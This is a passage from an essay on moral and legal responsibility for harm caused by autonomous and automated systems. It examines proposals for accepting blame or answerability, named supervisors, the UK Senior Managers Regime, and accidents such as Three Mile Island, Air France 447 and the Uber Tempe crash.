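Champagne and Tonkens respond in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023), which also extends their proposal from weapons to all autonomous robots. They argue that the person who vouches for a robot also switches it on, and that the harm would not have occurred if she had not vouched for it. Although she could not have known that the robot would cause harm, she should have known that harm was possible. They call this "indirect fault" and consider it enough for blame when she has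 consented to be blamed and no more direct fault can be found.

This probably does not escape the objection. If someone switches on a machine knowing that it might injure people, and the risk is unreasonable, she is at fault for taking it whether or not she signed anything. If the risk is reasonable and she takes proper precautions, she is like the lorry driver, who also knew when he set off that lorries sometimes kill people. The signature may still help to prove a fault that already existed, because a commander who has signed a list of known dangers cannot later claim that she had never heard of them.

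Champagne and Tonkens could rely more heavily on another remark in the same paper, that a person who vouches for a robot has promised a good outcome, not merely hoped for one. Breaking a promise is often a fault, so on this version signing would affect whether the person is at fault. But one of their examples of vouching is a parent who guarantees a grown child's mortgage. If the child stops paying, the parent owes the money, but nobody blames her for the missed payments. She would deserve blame if she refused to pay, or if she gave the guarantee knowing she could not afford it. A guarantee therefore creates a duty to make good a loss, which may be valuable to the victim but is not the same as blame.

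The objection is also a problem for the moral gambit, because the better the safeguards work, the less there is to blame an officer for. An officer who followed all eight recommendations would have understood the weapon, had a good reason to use it and taken every precaution. If it then did something unpredictable, it would be hard to say what she had done wrong.

### Strict liability and the freedom to refuse

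A defender of the blank check might give up on moral blame and turn to strict liability offences in criminal law. A court can convict someone of such an offence by finding that she did what the law prohibits, without proof that she was blameworthy. A state could treat a commander whose weapons broke the law of war the same way.

Kiener replies that the usual justifications for strict liability do not apply to the commander. Most strict liability offences are minor regulatory ones that carry little stigma, whereas killing surrendering soldiers is a war crime. Strict liability also tends to fall on the people who benefit most from a dangerous activity, but the commander uses the weapons to protect her troops and serve her country. Kiener thinks the main problem is that strict liability puts a heavy burden on someone who has little control over whether she will have to bear it.

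Under Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check" proposal, a commander consents to responsibility only once, when she takes up the post, and she cannot foresee which harms she will be liable for. After that, despite having consented, she is in the same position as anyone else under strict liability. The arrangement would be fairer to her if she could accept or decline responsibility more freely while in the post. But she might decline, and then nobody would be responsible for what the weapon did. Giving her enough discretion to make the proposal fair would therefore mean that it could not guarantee closing the responsibility gap.

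Champagne and Tonkens have a better answer to Kiener's dilemma than to the objection about blame, although they developed it for another purpose. In the 2023 version, they require that nobody activate a robot until someone has vouched for it. If the commander declines, the weapon stays switched off and there is no harm to answer for. The dilemma arises only if the weapon will be used whether or not anyone accepts responsibility. If accepting responsibility is a condition of activating the weapon, not of holding the job, the commander can be fully free to decline without leaving a gap.

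This depends on people obeying the rule, which may be difficult when her superiors want the mission to go ahead. It also doesn't address the stigma or the unforeseeable harms, so it is a weak argument for punishing her. The argument would work better for a burden lighter than punishment.

### Taking answerability instead of blame

Kiener proposes answerability as the lighter burden because it does not imply fault. Besides an explanation, a person who accepts it may owe the victim an apology, continuing concern for his recovery and efforts to prevent the same thing from happening again. She can accept it before or after any harm occurs.

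His main argument for this power is an analogy with promising. According to the philosopher David Owens, a promise gives authority to the person who receives it, because she can either insist on it or release the promisor from it. Owens thinks the power to promise exists because it serves people's interests in holding such authority and in being able to grant it to others.

Kiener argues that people who suffer harm have a similar interest. An injured pedestrian wants somebody to owe him an explanation, not just to give him information, so that his injury is a matter between people and not only an insurance claim. He also has an interest in being able to decide whether to insist on that explanation. If there is an accountability gap, nobody owes him one until someone chooses to take on the obligation. Those involved in causing the harm also benefit, because they gain a way to help him. Because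 their interests also count, the argument supports a fairly modest burden like answerability but not a power to accept punishment.

One might object that the victim's needs are enough to create an obligation, even if nobody accepts responsibility. If an explanation would help him greatly and be easy to give, perhaps whoever can give it ought to. Kiener answers that wanting someone to have an obligation does not give them one. A man may badly want his neighbour to be obliged to paint his house, but that does not oblige her to do it. A general duty to help people might require somebody to give an explanation, but the victim would not have a claim against anyone in particular. Nor could that duty require a genuine apology, because apologising means admitting responsibility.

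The example of the house also raises a difficulty for Kiener's own view. If wanting an obligation to exist does not create it, it is unclear why an interest in having a power should create the power. The best reply is probably that the obligation needs more justification, because it would require the neighbour to paint the house without her agreement, whereas the power to take answerability only lets people bind themselves.

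Kiener's other argument is contractualist. Contractualists such as Scanlon hold that the correct moral principles are the ones nobody could reasonably reject. Gary Watson used this idea to defend the power to promise, and Kiener applies it to answerability. Victims gain from a principle that lets people make themselves answerable, and those who take on the burden do so by choice. People might reasonably reject a version that exposed them to punishment or let total strangers claim responsibility, but Kiener's version does neither. The argument relies on the same interests as the analogy with promising, so the two are not fully independent. Neither will convince anyone who thinks victims want an explanation but do not care whether someone owes it to them.

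Kiener requires that the person accepting responsibility have been involved in developing or using the system. Someone with no connection to it could not explain much, and the victim might find her offer insulting or suspect her of protecting someone else. Kiener also distinguishes how close a person's involvement was to the harm from how important it was. A user is often closer in time and place, while an engineer may have contributed more to what the system did. Acceptance is worth more when the involvement was both close and important.

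Champagne and Tonkens reject accepting responsibility after the event and call people who attempt it "martyrs". They point out that a Hollywood celebrity cannot ask to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur, and that an offer made after the event comes too late to deter anything. These are good objections to accepting punishment, but they have less force against Kiener. The celebrity was not involved, and an engineer who visits an injured man to explain a fault is not asking to go to prison. Champagne and Tonkens also argue that a robot that someone controls is just a complicated tool and needs no special solution. That division is too sharp for supervised automation, because Parry has some control over each delivery vehicle, but only if she happens to be paying attention to it at the right moment.

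Kiener admits that his proposal can close a gap in answerability but not necessarily one in liability to blame or punishment, and that there may be nobody willing to accept responsibility, since doing so is voluntary. He thinks that accepting responsibility can be morally obligatory when the harm is severe and no one else could do so in a meaningful way. It can also be a condition of certain positions, in his view, although even this does not guarantee that the gap will close completely. Kiener has since argued that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Acceptance could still be useful in that case, because when responsibility is spread thinly over many people, one of them can take on the main share and give the victim somebody to turn to.

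| Proposal | What the person accepts | When | Who can accept it | Can it come with a job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank check | Blame and punishment | Before use | Originally a senior commander or politician; later anyone who activates a robot | Yes, if the duties are clear and she takes the job freely |
| Moral gambit | Blame or praise, as a judgement on her character | Before use | Those who design, develop or deploy a non-lethal weapon | No |
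| Taking answerability | Explaining, apologising and following up | Before or after the harm | People involved in developing or using the system | Yes |

### Acceptance as a condition of employment

Champagne and Tonkens imagine a president or general who has sought a powerful office and could manage without it, but Parry needs her wages. They do briefly discuss employment in 2023, arguing that taking a job with well-defined responsibilities, including answering for a robot, counts as accepting them. They contrast this with being "voluntold", where a group assigns responsibility to someone who never consented. They regard that as a way of framing the person, and as unjust even if the robot never harms anyone.

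Needing the money does not by itself make an agreement involuntary. A nurse who works nights because she has rent to pay still has a duty to turn up. What the worker knew when she agreed matters more. If Parry's contract said that she would answer for the vehicles but did not mention how many she would monitor or how often they failed, she did not give informed consent. If the company increased the number of vehicles from two to six after she signed, she had agreed to a different job.

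The supervisor also needs some choice after she takes the job. If she can take a vehicle out of service when she has too many to watch, she in effect renews her agreement each time she keeps it running. If she can only resign, she is in much the same position as Kiener's commander, who chooses once and then has to accept whatever happens.

How much choice the supervisor needs depends on what she is accepting. An employer can reasonably require staff to explain what they did at work, and few people would call that coercion. It would be much harder to justify a contract in which an hourly worker accepted the blame for everything six vehicles might do, because the company designed the job, knows more about the risks and keeps the savings. So Taddeo and Blanchard have good reason to say that the kind of responsibility they have in mind cannot come with a job, and Kiener can consistently allow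 that answerability can.

### Designation by law

A statute can give someone duties and make her liable for damages without her consent. Champagne and Tonkens doubt that it can make her morally responsible in the same way. They argue that even if everyone has tacitly agreed to live under the law, that agreement does not explain why a particular person should be responsible for what a particular robot did.

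The law often sets the duties of a role but lets people choose whether to take it on. US regulations determine what a pilot in command must do, but a person normally takes on those duties by agreeing to fly the aircraft. Champagne and Tonkens compare vouching to marriage, which needs witnesses and documents as well as two willing people. Naming a supervisor for an automated system can combine law and consent in the same way if the law sets out the duties and a properly informed person chooses to take them on.

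The law could provide much of what Kiener wants even if no one voluntarily accepted responsibility. It could require a company to send a representative who knows the facts to meet the victim, show him the records and answer his questions. If the requirement is fair, the representative probably has a moral duty to comply as well as a legal one. But unless the statute gives the victim a right of his own, the representative owes the duty to the state, and a regulator decides whether to enforce it. The victim would then lack the authority that Kiener thinks matters to him. The law is also poor at producing apologies, since a court-ordered apology may show only that the speaker obeyed the court.

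A legal duty has the advantage of not depending on volunteers. It can bind a director who would never put her own name forward, and it still applies when everyone involved is afraid of being sued. A victim seeking explanations and records may care more about reliably getting them than about whether the person providing them agreed to in advance.

### Acceptance and the delivery accident

If Parry learned only after the accident that the company's form named her, she had not accepted responsibility, and Champagne and Tonkens would say the company had framed her. She might instead have read the form, known about the six vehicles and their failure rate, and signed willingly. Even then, she would not be to blame for the pedestrian's broken leg if she had a good reason to be dealing with vehicle two.

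Parry would owe the pedestrian an explanation, but she could give only a partial one. An engineer at the provider could explain the late braking, and the operations manager could explain the staffing. On Kiener's account, both were involved closely enough to make themselves answerable, even if they had signed nothing before the accident. An offer to do so from the manager would probably be worth more to the pedestrian than another conversation with Parry.

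Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and accepting responsibility helps most with the gap in moral accountability. It gives the pedestrian someone who owes him an explanation, and it closes the gap if that person understands what happened or can find out. Accepting responsibility cannot close the culpability gap, which closes only if someone was at fault, as the manager would be if she ignored evidence that one person could not watch six vehicles.

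To close the gap in active responsibility, the supervisor has to accept responsibility before the accident and have the power to act on it, for instance by refusing a sixth vehicle. The public accountability gap concerns the city's transport department, so neither Parry nor the manager can close it by accepting responsibility on the department's behalf. An official who took part in approving the route would have to accept that responsibility and explain the decision to a body that could question her, such as the city council.

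## The view that naming a supervisor makes automation safer

It may be reasonable to name a supervisor for the grocery company's next thousand shifts even if nobody deserves blame for the pedestrian's broken leg. People who defend naming on practical grounds judge it by the injuries it prevents. Parry might watch more carefully, or her manager might ask harder questions, because one of them will have to answer for the vehicles. If so, naming could be worthwhile even though it sometimes burdens a person who did nothing wrong. This argument depends more on evidence of how people behave when they know they are answerable than on a theory of blame.

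### What a name changes

People in a group often feel less responsible for acting because somebody else could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané let participants overhear what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent tried to help, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought there was one other listener and 31 per cent of those who thought there were four.

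The operations manager, the director, an engineer at the provider and the official who approved the route could each have asked whether one person can watch six of the delivery service's vehicles, but each could have assumed that someone else had already asked. Naming one of them as answerable makes that assumption harder to maintain, at least for her.

The seizure experiment supports naming only indirectly, because it changed the number of bystanders and did not put anyone in charge. A 2002 study of email by Barron and Yechiam is more direct evidence. People were more likely to answer a request addressed to them personally than one sent to a group, and their answers were longer and more helpful. But answering an email is much easier than monitoring six vehicles for a whole shift. Naming can also make other people less careful. An engineer who sees Parry's name on the form may conclude that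 the late braking is now Parry's problem, although Parry cannot change the software.

Naming a supervisor also gives that person a reason to refuse an unsafe deployment. Suppose the city required the operations manager to sign before the service could begin. She would want to see the failure rates first, and could decline to sign if the provider would not supply them.

Navies have long held captains to a similar standard. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, points out that under US Navy regulations a captain answers for her ship even while she is asleep. If the crew negligently causes a collision, she loses her command, because she should have built a crew that could act responsibly without her. Filler applies this to commanders who use AI. When a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the commander has to exercise her judgement earlier, when she sets its permitted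 targets and limits. Knowing that she cannot pass responsibility to the machine gives her a reason to set them carefully. However, Filler describes what command requires and gives no evidence that navies which dismiss captains have fewer collisions.

The third benefit is that other people know whom to warn. If a night-shift technician notices that the vehicles brake late when someone steps out from behind a parked lorry, having a name and telephone number may let the technician warn someone before the morning deliveries. This works without the threat of punishment, but the person named must be able to act on the warning. Parry could pass it on or keep a vehicle in the depot, if the company lets her. The operations manager could suspend the route.

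### How large a sanction would have to be

A simple calculation shows when the threat of a sanction gives a supervisor a reason to take more care. The figures are hypothetical and could be in any currency. The calculation assumes that:

- a dangerous failure occurs in 1 per cent of shifts, and never more than once in a shift;
- a supervisor taking ordinary care detects 20 per cent of failures, and always prevents the harm when she detects one;
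- extra care costs her 100 per shift in effort and lost pay;
- she receives a fixed sanction for every failure she misses, however careful she was;
- she knows these figures and wants only to keep her own average costs down.

Suppose that extra care raises detection from 20 to 60 per cent. With ordinary care the supervisor misses a failure in 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 of her shifts, and with extra care in 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004. Extra care spares her an average of 0.004 sanctions per shift. It is worth more than 100 to her only if the sanction exceeds 25,000, since 0.004 × 25,000 = 100.

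If extra care raises detection only to 22 per cent, perhaps because most alerts come too late, she misses a failure in 0.01 × 0.78 = 0.0078 of her shifts. Extra care then reduces her expected sanctions by only 0.0002 per shift, so the sanction must exceed 100 ÷ 0.0002 = 500,000 to make extra care worthwhile for her. In general, the sanction must exceed the cost of care divided by the product of the failure rate and the increase in detection.

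| | Care raises detection from 20% to 60% | Care raises detection from 20% to 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures missed in 10,000 shifts with ordinary care | 80 | 80 |
| Failures missed in 10,000 shifts with extra care | 40 | 78 |
| Sanction needed if every miss leads to one | 25,000 | 500,000 |
| Sanction needed if one miss in ten leads to one | 250,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Average cost of these sanctions per shift to a careful supervisor | 100 | 3,900 |

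Few people on Parry's wages could pay 500,000. If she had 50,000 to lose, a larger fine would deter her no more than one of 50,000. With detection rising only to 22 per cent, extra care would then save her an average of 10 per shift, a tenth of what it costs. The risk of losing her job would add to the threat, but probably not enough to make the extra care worthwhile. Insurance weakens the threat further. Germany requires the vehicle's keeper to buy insurance covering the technical supervisor, which protects both the supervisor and the victim but also gives the supervisor less to fear.

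Even a supervisor who could pay the sanctions would have little reason to take the job. If she were as careful as possible, she would still miss 78 failures in 10,000 shifts and pay an average of 3,900 per shift in sanctions.

The calculation is different for someone who can change the working conditions. Suppose a second supervisor would raise detection from 20 to 60 per cent and cost the company 300 per shift. A sanction on the company would have to exceed 300 ÷ 0.004 = 75,000 for each missed failure, which a grocery chain could afford. A much smaller sanction on the operations manager personally might work, since she would not pay the extra wages herself.

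The model leaves out conscience. Most people would try to avoid injuring a pedestrian even without the threat of a fine, so the sanction needed to make a supervisor careful is probably smaller than the model predicts. But if trying harder hardly improves detection, a conscientious supervisor will miss nearly as many failures as an indifferent one.

### The Senior Managers Regime

The main precedent for naming people in advance comes from British finance. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In 2013 it concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority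 (FCA) runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

Each senior manager has a "statement of responsibilities" that sets out what she answers for. Some duties come with a post, so the head of operations, for example, is responsible for the firm's internal operations and technology. The firm must divide other duties, such as overseeing outsourcing and protecting whistleblowers, among its senior managers. It must also draw up a map of who manages what. The regulators approve senior managers before they start work, while the firm certifies each year that less senior staff in risky jobs are fit to do those jobs.

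A senior manager must take "reasonable steps" to keep her part of the business under effective control and make sure that it follows the rules. She does not automatically break the rules when something goes wrong in her department. She may delegate, but she must take reasonable steps in doing so. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains that the regulator may consider the size and complexity of the firm, and whether the manager arranged and monitored any delegation properly.

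If a reasonable-steps test means that a careful supervisor is never sanctioned, taking extra care removes her entire risk of a sanction, which is 0.008 per shift. Any sanction above 100 ÷ 0.008 = 12,500 is then enough to make extra care worthwhile, far less than under the original assumptions. But this threshold is the same whether care raises detection to 60 per cent or only to 22 per cent, so the test can lead people to spend time on precautions that hardly prevent anything, as long as a regulator will accept them as reasonable. The test works well only if the regulator knows which precautions are effective.

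### What the official evaluations found

Most of the evidence that the regime changed behaviour comes from people describing their own industry. In the PRA's survey of banks and insurers, 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of firms said the regime had brought meaningful changes for the better. Some firms gave examples, such as better handovers between senior staff and clearer board responsibilities. The PRA itself advised caution in interpreting a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates. The sample was also small. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the PRA surveyed roughly 120 firms, less than a tenth of those it regulated.

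The FCA had looked at banks a year earlier in its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* (2019). It interviewed 45 people at 15 firms, according to Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* (2019), and did not check their answers against documents, according to Worksmart's *FCA's SMCR Stocktake Report*.

Ordinary employees are somewhat better witnesses because they have less reason to praise their bosses. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked them each year whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. This is encouraging, but the survey measured opinion, the range of employees it covered widened over those years, and it had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

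The records of what firms and regulators did are less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting a responsible person's variable pay after nearly 400 serious events. The PRA could not confirm that the regime had added anything to this practice, which rests on older rules about bonuses. Between January 2016 and late 2020, it opened investigations into 26 individuals, and the cases completed by then mainly concerned breaches of earlier standards. Firms must also notify the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. There were about 7,850 senior management posts, but in about four and a half years the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, a number it called modest.

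Low numbers may mean that senior managers behaved well because they feared punishment, or that firms were reluctant to discipline their own executives. It remains unproven that the regime made banks safer. The evaluation did not compare rates of misconduct or bank failure with what would have happened without the regime, and other banking reforms were taking effect at the same time. There is reasonable evidence, however, that the regime made responsibilities clearer and gave regulators a person to ask. In a 2019 internal survey, about 70 per cent of PRA supervisors said it helped them hold individuals to account.

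### The reforms of 2026 and the use of AI

In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), HM Treasury concluded that several of the regime's statutory requirements brought no additional improvement in governance or conduct. Firms with many certified staff told it that annual certification meant thousands of assessments without clear benefit. A reasonable-steps test can encourage this sort of unproductive care. But firms bear the regime's costs, so their complaints, like their praise in 2020, are not neutral.

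The first reforms, which included changes to criminal record checks and the time allowed for temporary cover, mostly took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). On 22 October the two regulators proposed to abolish certification and to let firms notify them of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports that final rules should follow in the second half of 2027, if Parliament changes the law. According to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026), the FCA estimates that the regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that its proposals would cut this by about 53 per cent. The FCA accepts that ending certification could introduce risks, and Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026) notes that the FCA has asked whether to keep certification for some jobs.

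Firms would still name senior managers. They would still have to keep the managers' statements of responsibilities up to date, but would no longer have to send each revised statement to the regulators. Managers whom the regulators had not approved in advance would still have the same duty of responsibility as the others, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026).

The regime's general duties cover technology, although it was not written with AI in mind. The PRA had already issued guidance on senior managers' responsibility for algorithmic trading, in which software places orders on financial markets. For new risks, it recommended using existing posts and responsibilities wherever possible. Under that approach, a bank would need to know whose statement covered each system, but would not need a special senior manager for AI.

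At the bank that named a junior clerk to oversee its loan-scoring system, the regulator would use the regime to examine the conduct of a senior manager, such as the head of operations, rather than the clerk's. The manager would have a good case that she took reasonable steps if she had tested the system on past applications, trained the clerk and given the clerk authority to overrule it, but a poor one if she had relied on the supplier's assurances and never asked how often the clerk overruled a score.

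The regime is a better precedent for naming the grocery company's director than for naming Parry, because a senior manager has a budget, a staff and usually months to act, while Parry had two seconds. Evaluations of the regime do not compare failure rates for automated systems, so they provide no direct evidence that naming a director would make the vehicles safer.

### When nobody enforces the responsibility

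In 2023 the philosopher Chomanski raised two objections to the moral gambit, in which people who build or use autonomous weapons accept responsibility for unpredicted harm. Both objections apply to most schemes for making people careful by naming them. The first is that an institution may promise to hold such people to account and then not do it.

His main example is a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, along with seven children and two other adults. The Pentagon at first described the strike as necessary to prevent an attack on its troops, then admitted in September that it had been a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violations of law but left discipline to commanders. Two senior generals recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary approved their recommendation in December.

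The armed forces could name the people who had ordered and carried out the strike, but Chomanski argues that they lacked an incentive to punish them. He cites a 2014 report by Amnesty International on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which found that US military justice depended heavily on soldiers' own accounts and that commanders decided whether a case went to trial. A commander has little reason to press for a trial that might expose her own mistakes. Chomanski also doubts that politicians, journalists or voters would provide that incentive, because they know little about military operations and depend on officials for information.

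The Kabul case is less clear than he suggests, because a decision not to punish is a failure of enforcement only if someone was at fault. If the people involved made a reasonable mistake given the information they had, punishing them would have been unfair. But a finding of no fault is hard to trust when it comes from the organisation that carried out the strike.

Giving enforcement to an outsider helps only if the outsider finds out about misconduct. The Senior Managers Regime lets the PRA and FCA investigate executives, and a city could do something similar with delivery vehicles. But the PRA's 16 notifications came from firms that had disciplined their own senior managers, so that part of the regime relies on self-policing, much as military justice does. A regulator of delivery vehicles would do better to require automatic records of alerts and collisions than to wait for the company to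 report its own managers.

Chomanski grants that responsibility has some effect without official sanctions, since an officer may hold herself responsible and people outside the armed forces may blame her publicly. The benefits of clarity would also remain, because the technician with a warning would still know whom to telephone. But deterrence would be weaker. In the calculation above, if only one missed failure in ten leads to a sanction, the sanction has to be ten times larger to have the same effect.

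### When people become too cautious

His second objection assumes that the institution does enforce responsibility. People may then avoid blame by refusing to use a system that would save lives. Chomanski compares them to officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Critics have long argued that the public blames these officials for approving a dangerous drug but not for deaths while a good drug awaits approval.

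Henry Miller, who led the agency's review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, described one such case. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller got the supervisor's boss to sign while the supervisor was on holiday.

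Chomanski imagines an officer called Kay in the same position. She could deploy an autonomous weapon where the expected benefits clearly outweigh the risks, but an ethics audit of the weapon is not quite finished, and by custom the armed forces do not use systems under audit. Kay waits, because she will be blamed if she deploys the weapon and it fails, but not if she holds back and civilians die. As evidence that soldiers can behave like this, Chomanski cites the legal scholars Ryngaert and Schrijver, who observed 20 years after the Srebrenica massacre that UN peacekeepers still feared penalties for action more than for inaction. He does not claim that this fear was the main reason the peacekeepers at Srebrenica did not act. These examples make over-caution plausible, but they do not show how common it would be.

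Parry could face the same temptation. If the city fined her for every injured pedestrian but never for a blocked fire station, she would do best to leave vehicle two where it was and watch the other five. A fire engine might then arrive late at a house across town, and nobody would connect the delay with her.

One reply is to hold people responsible for unreasonable inaction as well. Filler argues that a commander is still to blame if she rejects a more precise, tightly constrained AI system in favour of a less discriminating human process, even if the AI is less proven and the human process more predictable, because she accepts harm she could have foreseen and avoided. This responsibility is fair in principle but harder to enforce, because a fire that spread for an extra five minutes leaves less evidence of who was at fault than a collision does. A city could at least record how often supervisors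 stop vehicles and what the stops delay, and judge supervisors on harm from delays as well as from collisions.

A reasonable-steps test also reduces the pressure to refuse, because a person who took sensible precautions has less to fear from an accident. Experience in finance mildly supports this. Before the Senior Managers Regime began, some people feared it would scare off good candidates. The PRA found that most firms could still recruit the people they needed and that early nervousness had faded, although some firms had trouble attracting technology specialists from outside finance. Some interviewees also warned that firms might make "safe" appointments by replacing a manager with someone similar, but the PRA had too little data to say whether this was happening. These findings also cover only recruitment, and over-caution might appear elsewhere.

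Whether the threat of blame makes a person too cautious also depends on the pressures she already faces. Kay loses nothing by waiting, so the threat makes her even more inclined to wait. The grocery company's operations manager loses the company money whenever a vehicle stands idle, and her bosses will notice, so the threat of a sanction may only balance the pressure to keep the vehicles moving. Unless the company pays Parry by the delivery, she earns the same wage whether the vehicles move or not, so a heavy sanction is more likely to make her stop them too often.

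## The view that the named supervisor absorbs blame for the machine

The practical case for naming a supervisor depends on the threat of blame reaching someone who can prevent the next accident. Critics expect the blame to fall on whoever was nearest the machine. If Parry's name is on the form, reporters and police have someone to ask about on the evening of the accident, but it may take months to find out why the vehicle braked late and who decided that one person could watch six vehicles. Critics fear that by then most people will have decided whom to blame.

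### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human supervisor can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over what it did. The title refers to the parts of a car that fold in a collision so that the people inside absorb less of the force. The supervisor instead protects the machine's reputation, and with it the companies, managers and regulators responsible for the machine.

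In her explanation, designers give the machine most of the moment-to-moment control because they consider it more reliable, and they keep a human to deal with whatever they did not foresee. The human therefore has to take over suddenly, when something has already gone wrong, after a long period with little to do and perhaps little practice. The rules on responsibility have not changed to reflect this. Courts still treat the pilot in command as the person responsible for the aircraft, even though software now does most of the flying.

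Certification also shifts blame onto the pilot. Regulators approve an autopilot on the condition that it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it disconnects and gives her that time, it has worked correctly, even if she then misunderstands what the aircraft is doing and crashes. No certificate covers the interaction between pilot and software, so officially only the pilot can have failed.

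Elish distinguishes a moral crumple zone, which nobody has to plan, from an ordinary scapegoat. Her evidence is accidents and the press coverage of them, mainly in the United States, and she is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She thinks these perceptions can influence official reports and legal rules, and may discourage people who believe they were at fault from using their legal rights. She does not oppose automation, which she credits with making air travel much safer.

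### Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, switched off pumps that would have helped save the reactor. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe had accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The automatic system shut the reactor down and started backup pumps. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure, but it jammed open and cooling water drained out. Workers had also left valves closed after a test two days earlier, which blocked some of the backup water.

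The operators could see very little of this. A light on the control panel showed that the relief valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed. No gauge directly measured the water around the core, so they inferred the amount from the level in a connected tank, which stayed high while the core was losing water. With alarms sounding, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the pumps. The core lacked adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of it melted, although nobody died as a direct result.

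The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Elish adds that they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Even so, less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error in a front-page headline. Elish also quotes the presidential commission's finding that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. This is weaker evidence for her argument than it appears, because the commission explained that human failures included those of the organisations that built, ran and regulated the plant, and it called for control rooms that suited the people working in them.

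Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, faced the legal consequences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined it $155,000. In 1984 it pleaded guilty to one criminal charge, and did not contest six others, over how it had measured and recorded leaks before the accident. Nobody prosecuted the operators for shutting off the pumps.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In normal flight an A330's computers override any pilot input that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. That night ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a mode that does not prevent stalls.

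The captain was out of the cockpit. One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose and stalled the aircraft. The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose, and a synthetic voice was announcing "STALL", so the pilots had some of the information they needed. But when the nose was very high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct action, then made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. The two sticks also moved independently, and for a time one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back, neither aware of what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

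France's accident investigators, the BEA, concluded that the frozen sensors had started the sequence and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. They also cited the crew's training and the way the aircraft presented information. According to Elish, American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and that airlines had begun to replace the sensors.

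The pilots had died, so no court could try them. The case against Airbus and Air France took 17 years. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, other judges revived it in 2021, and a criminal court acquitted both companies in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), that court found some imprudent errors but no indisputable causal link with the accident. On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

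In the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), a summary of the faults it found, the court listed four by Airbus:

- The cockpit display did not tell the crew what had caused the failure. The court thought a simple message in the first few seconds would have helped them to react properly.
- Airbus had not introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall of this kind. Experts told the court that the crew could still have saved the aircraft at 35,000 feet.
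- Airbus rated the sensor failure "major" when it should have rated it "hazardous". The higher rating would have allowed the European regulator to order corrective measures and the grounding of the aircraft.
- It was slow to tell airlines about the danger, which delayed decisions about training.

Air France had not adequately trained its pilots for what they faced. It had also made too little use of reports from its own crews, who had encountered the same icing several times in 2008 and 2009.

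The judges called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The summary supports a more limited conclusion, that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation in which people died. This leaves room for the pilots' mistakes as a more immediate cause, but the court rejected Airbus's argument that those mistakes were the only cause and broke the causal chain.

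Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. In its press statement *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objected that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the public prosecutors' submissions. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that another full trial was possible (*Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*). The fines amount to a few minutes of either company's revenue, but the same article quotes Daniele Lamy, whose son died in the crash, as saying that the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots. A French pilots' union also welcomed the verdict, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

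### The Uber crash in Tempe

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the self-driving system failed. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

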